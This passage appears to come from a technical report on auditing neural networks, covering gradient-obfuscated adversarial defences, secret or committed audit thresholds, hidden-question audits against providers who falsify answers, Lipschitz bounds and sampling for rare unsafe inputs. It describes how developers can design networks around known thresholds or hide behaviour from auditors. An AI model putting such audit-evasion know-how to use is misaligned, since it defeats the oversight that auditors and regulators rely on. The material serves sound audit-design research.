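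Searches for adversarial examples usually follow the slope of the network's output, but a thermometer code changes only in jumps, so it gives no useful slope to follow. Buckman and colleagues had therefore designed a search for discrete inputs, but it was weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) repeated the evaluation with the same maximum change to each pixel, using a smooth approximation of the jumps to calculate slopes.

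| Network | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer code alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer code with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training without the thermometer code kept 47% accuracy, so adding the code had made the network less robust. The original results contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples made for a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the network, which should have done more damage, left it at 80%. Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined depended on hiding useful slopes. The new attacks overcame six completely and one partially.

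Athalye and colleagues recommended that researchers state exactly what an attacker is assumed to know, and test each finished defence with attacks designed for it. They also listed five warning signs of hidden slopes, such as random search finding adversarial examples that a slope-based search misses. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers had since started treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence works. It isn't proof, because slopes can be hidden without producing any of the five signs, a possibility Athalye and colleagues had raised themselves.

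An auditor who searches for a safe and an unsafe input with the same code could have the same problem. The code provides no useful gradient to guide the search, so a failure may mean only that the search was poor. The auditor would do better to search using the continuous activations and then check that the codes match.

### What each defence leaves open

Fixing thresholds before anyone sees the results prevents a developer from picking favourable ones afterwards. But a developer who knows the thresholds in advance can still design the network around them. An auditor can avoid this by keeping the thresholds secret and publishing a hash of the thresholds combined with a long random number, which stops anyone from confirming a guess. Revealing the thresholds and the number after the audit proves that the thresholds did not change. Secrecy offers little protection if the auditor uses a predictable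 rule, such as zero or the median, and it ends once the auditor reveals the thresholds.

Audits that hide their questions provide some evidence on the value of secrecy. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then deleted the advertisements those searches turned up. In their proposed audit, the company must commit to answers for a large pool of inputs. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers, using cryptography that hides which ones, and includes some check questions whose true answers are already known.

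They calculated how much this would help against a company that falsifies answers to hide half of its unfairness. In the reoffending data, the company would need 39 false answers to hide half the gap between racial groups in an open audit, and 156 in a hidden one. With 50 check questions, the chance of catching the company would rise from 68% to 90%. In a dataset of online posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the pool, the chance would rise only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The company also knows the whole pool, so it can still falsify answers throughout it or behave differently on inputs outside it. Hidden thresholds would probably have a similar weakness, because a developer may be able to hide a behaviour from a wide range of thresholds without knowing the exact ones.

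Varying the thresholds makes such a wide range harder to cover. Suppose the auditor keeps b's threshold at 0.5 and draws a's threshold at random between 0.1 and 0.9. A threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 isolates x10, and the auditor has a 25% chance of drawing one. With ten separate draws, the chance that at least one isolates x10 is 94%. But if x10 had an activation of 0.71 on neuron a, that chance would be only 12%. No threshold can separate inputs that differ only in neurons the auditor does not read.

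Access to continuous activations and weights can help an auditor rule out large changes in behavior caused by small differences in activation. Suppose two inputs differ by only 0.01 on neuron a and not at all on neuron b, but their safety scores are 1 and −1. If the later layers receive only these two activations, those layers must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 200, so an auditor who can prove that the constant is smaller has ruled this case out. For large networks, though, the available bounds are often too loose to rule out much. Even with this access, an auditor still has to work out which of thousands of neurons to examine and which inputs to try.

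Independent sampling within each class stops a developer from leaving inconvenient inputs out of the test. It is good at finding behaviour that is common within a class, but it is likely to miss a rare input that someone could seek out. If one input in a million is unsafe, 299 random samples have about a 0.03% chance of including an unsafe one, and a 95% chance would take about 3 million samples. An auditor has to search for such rare inputs directly.
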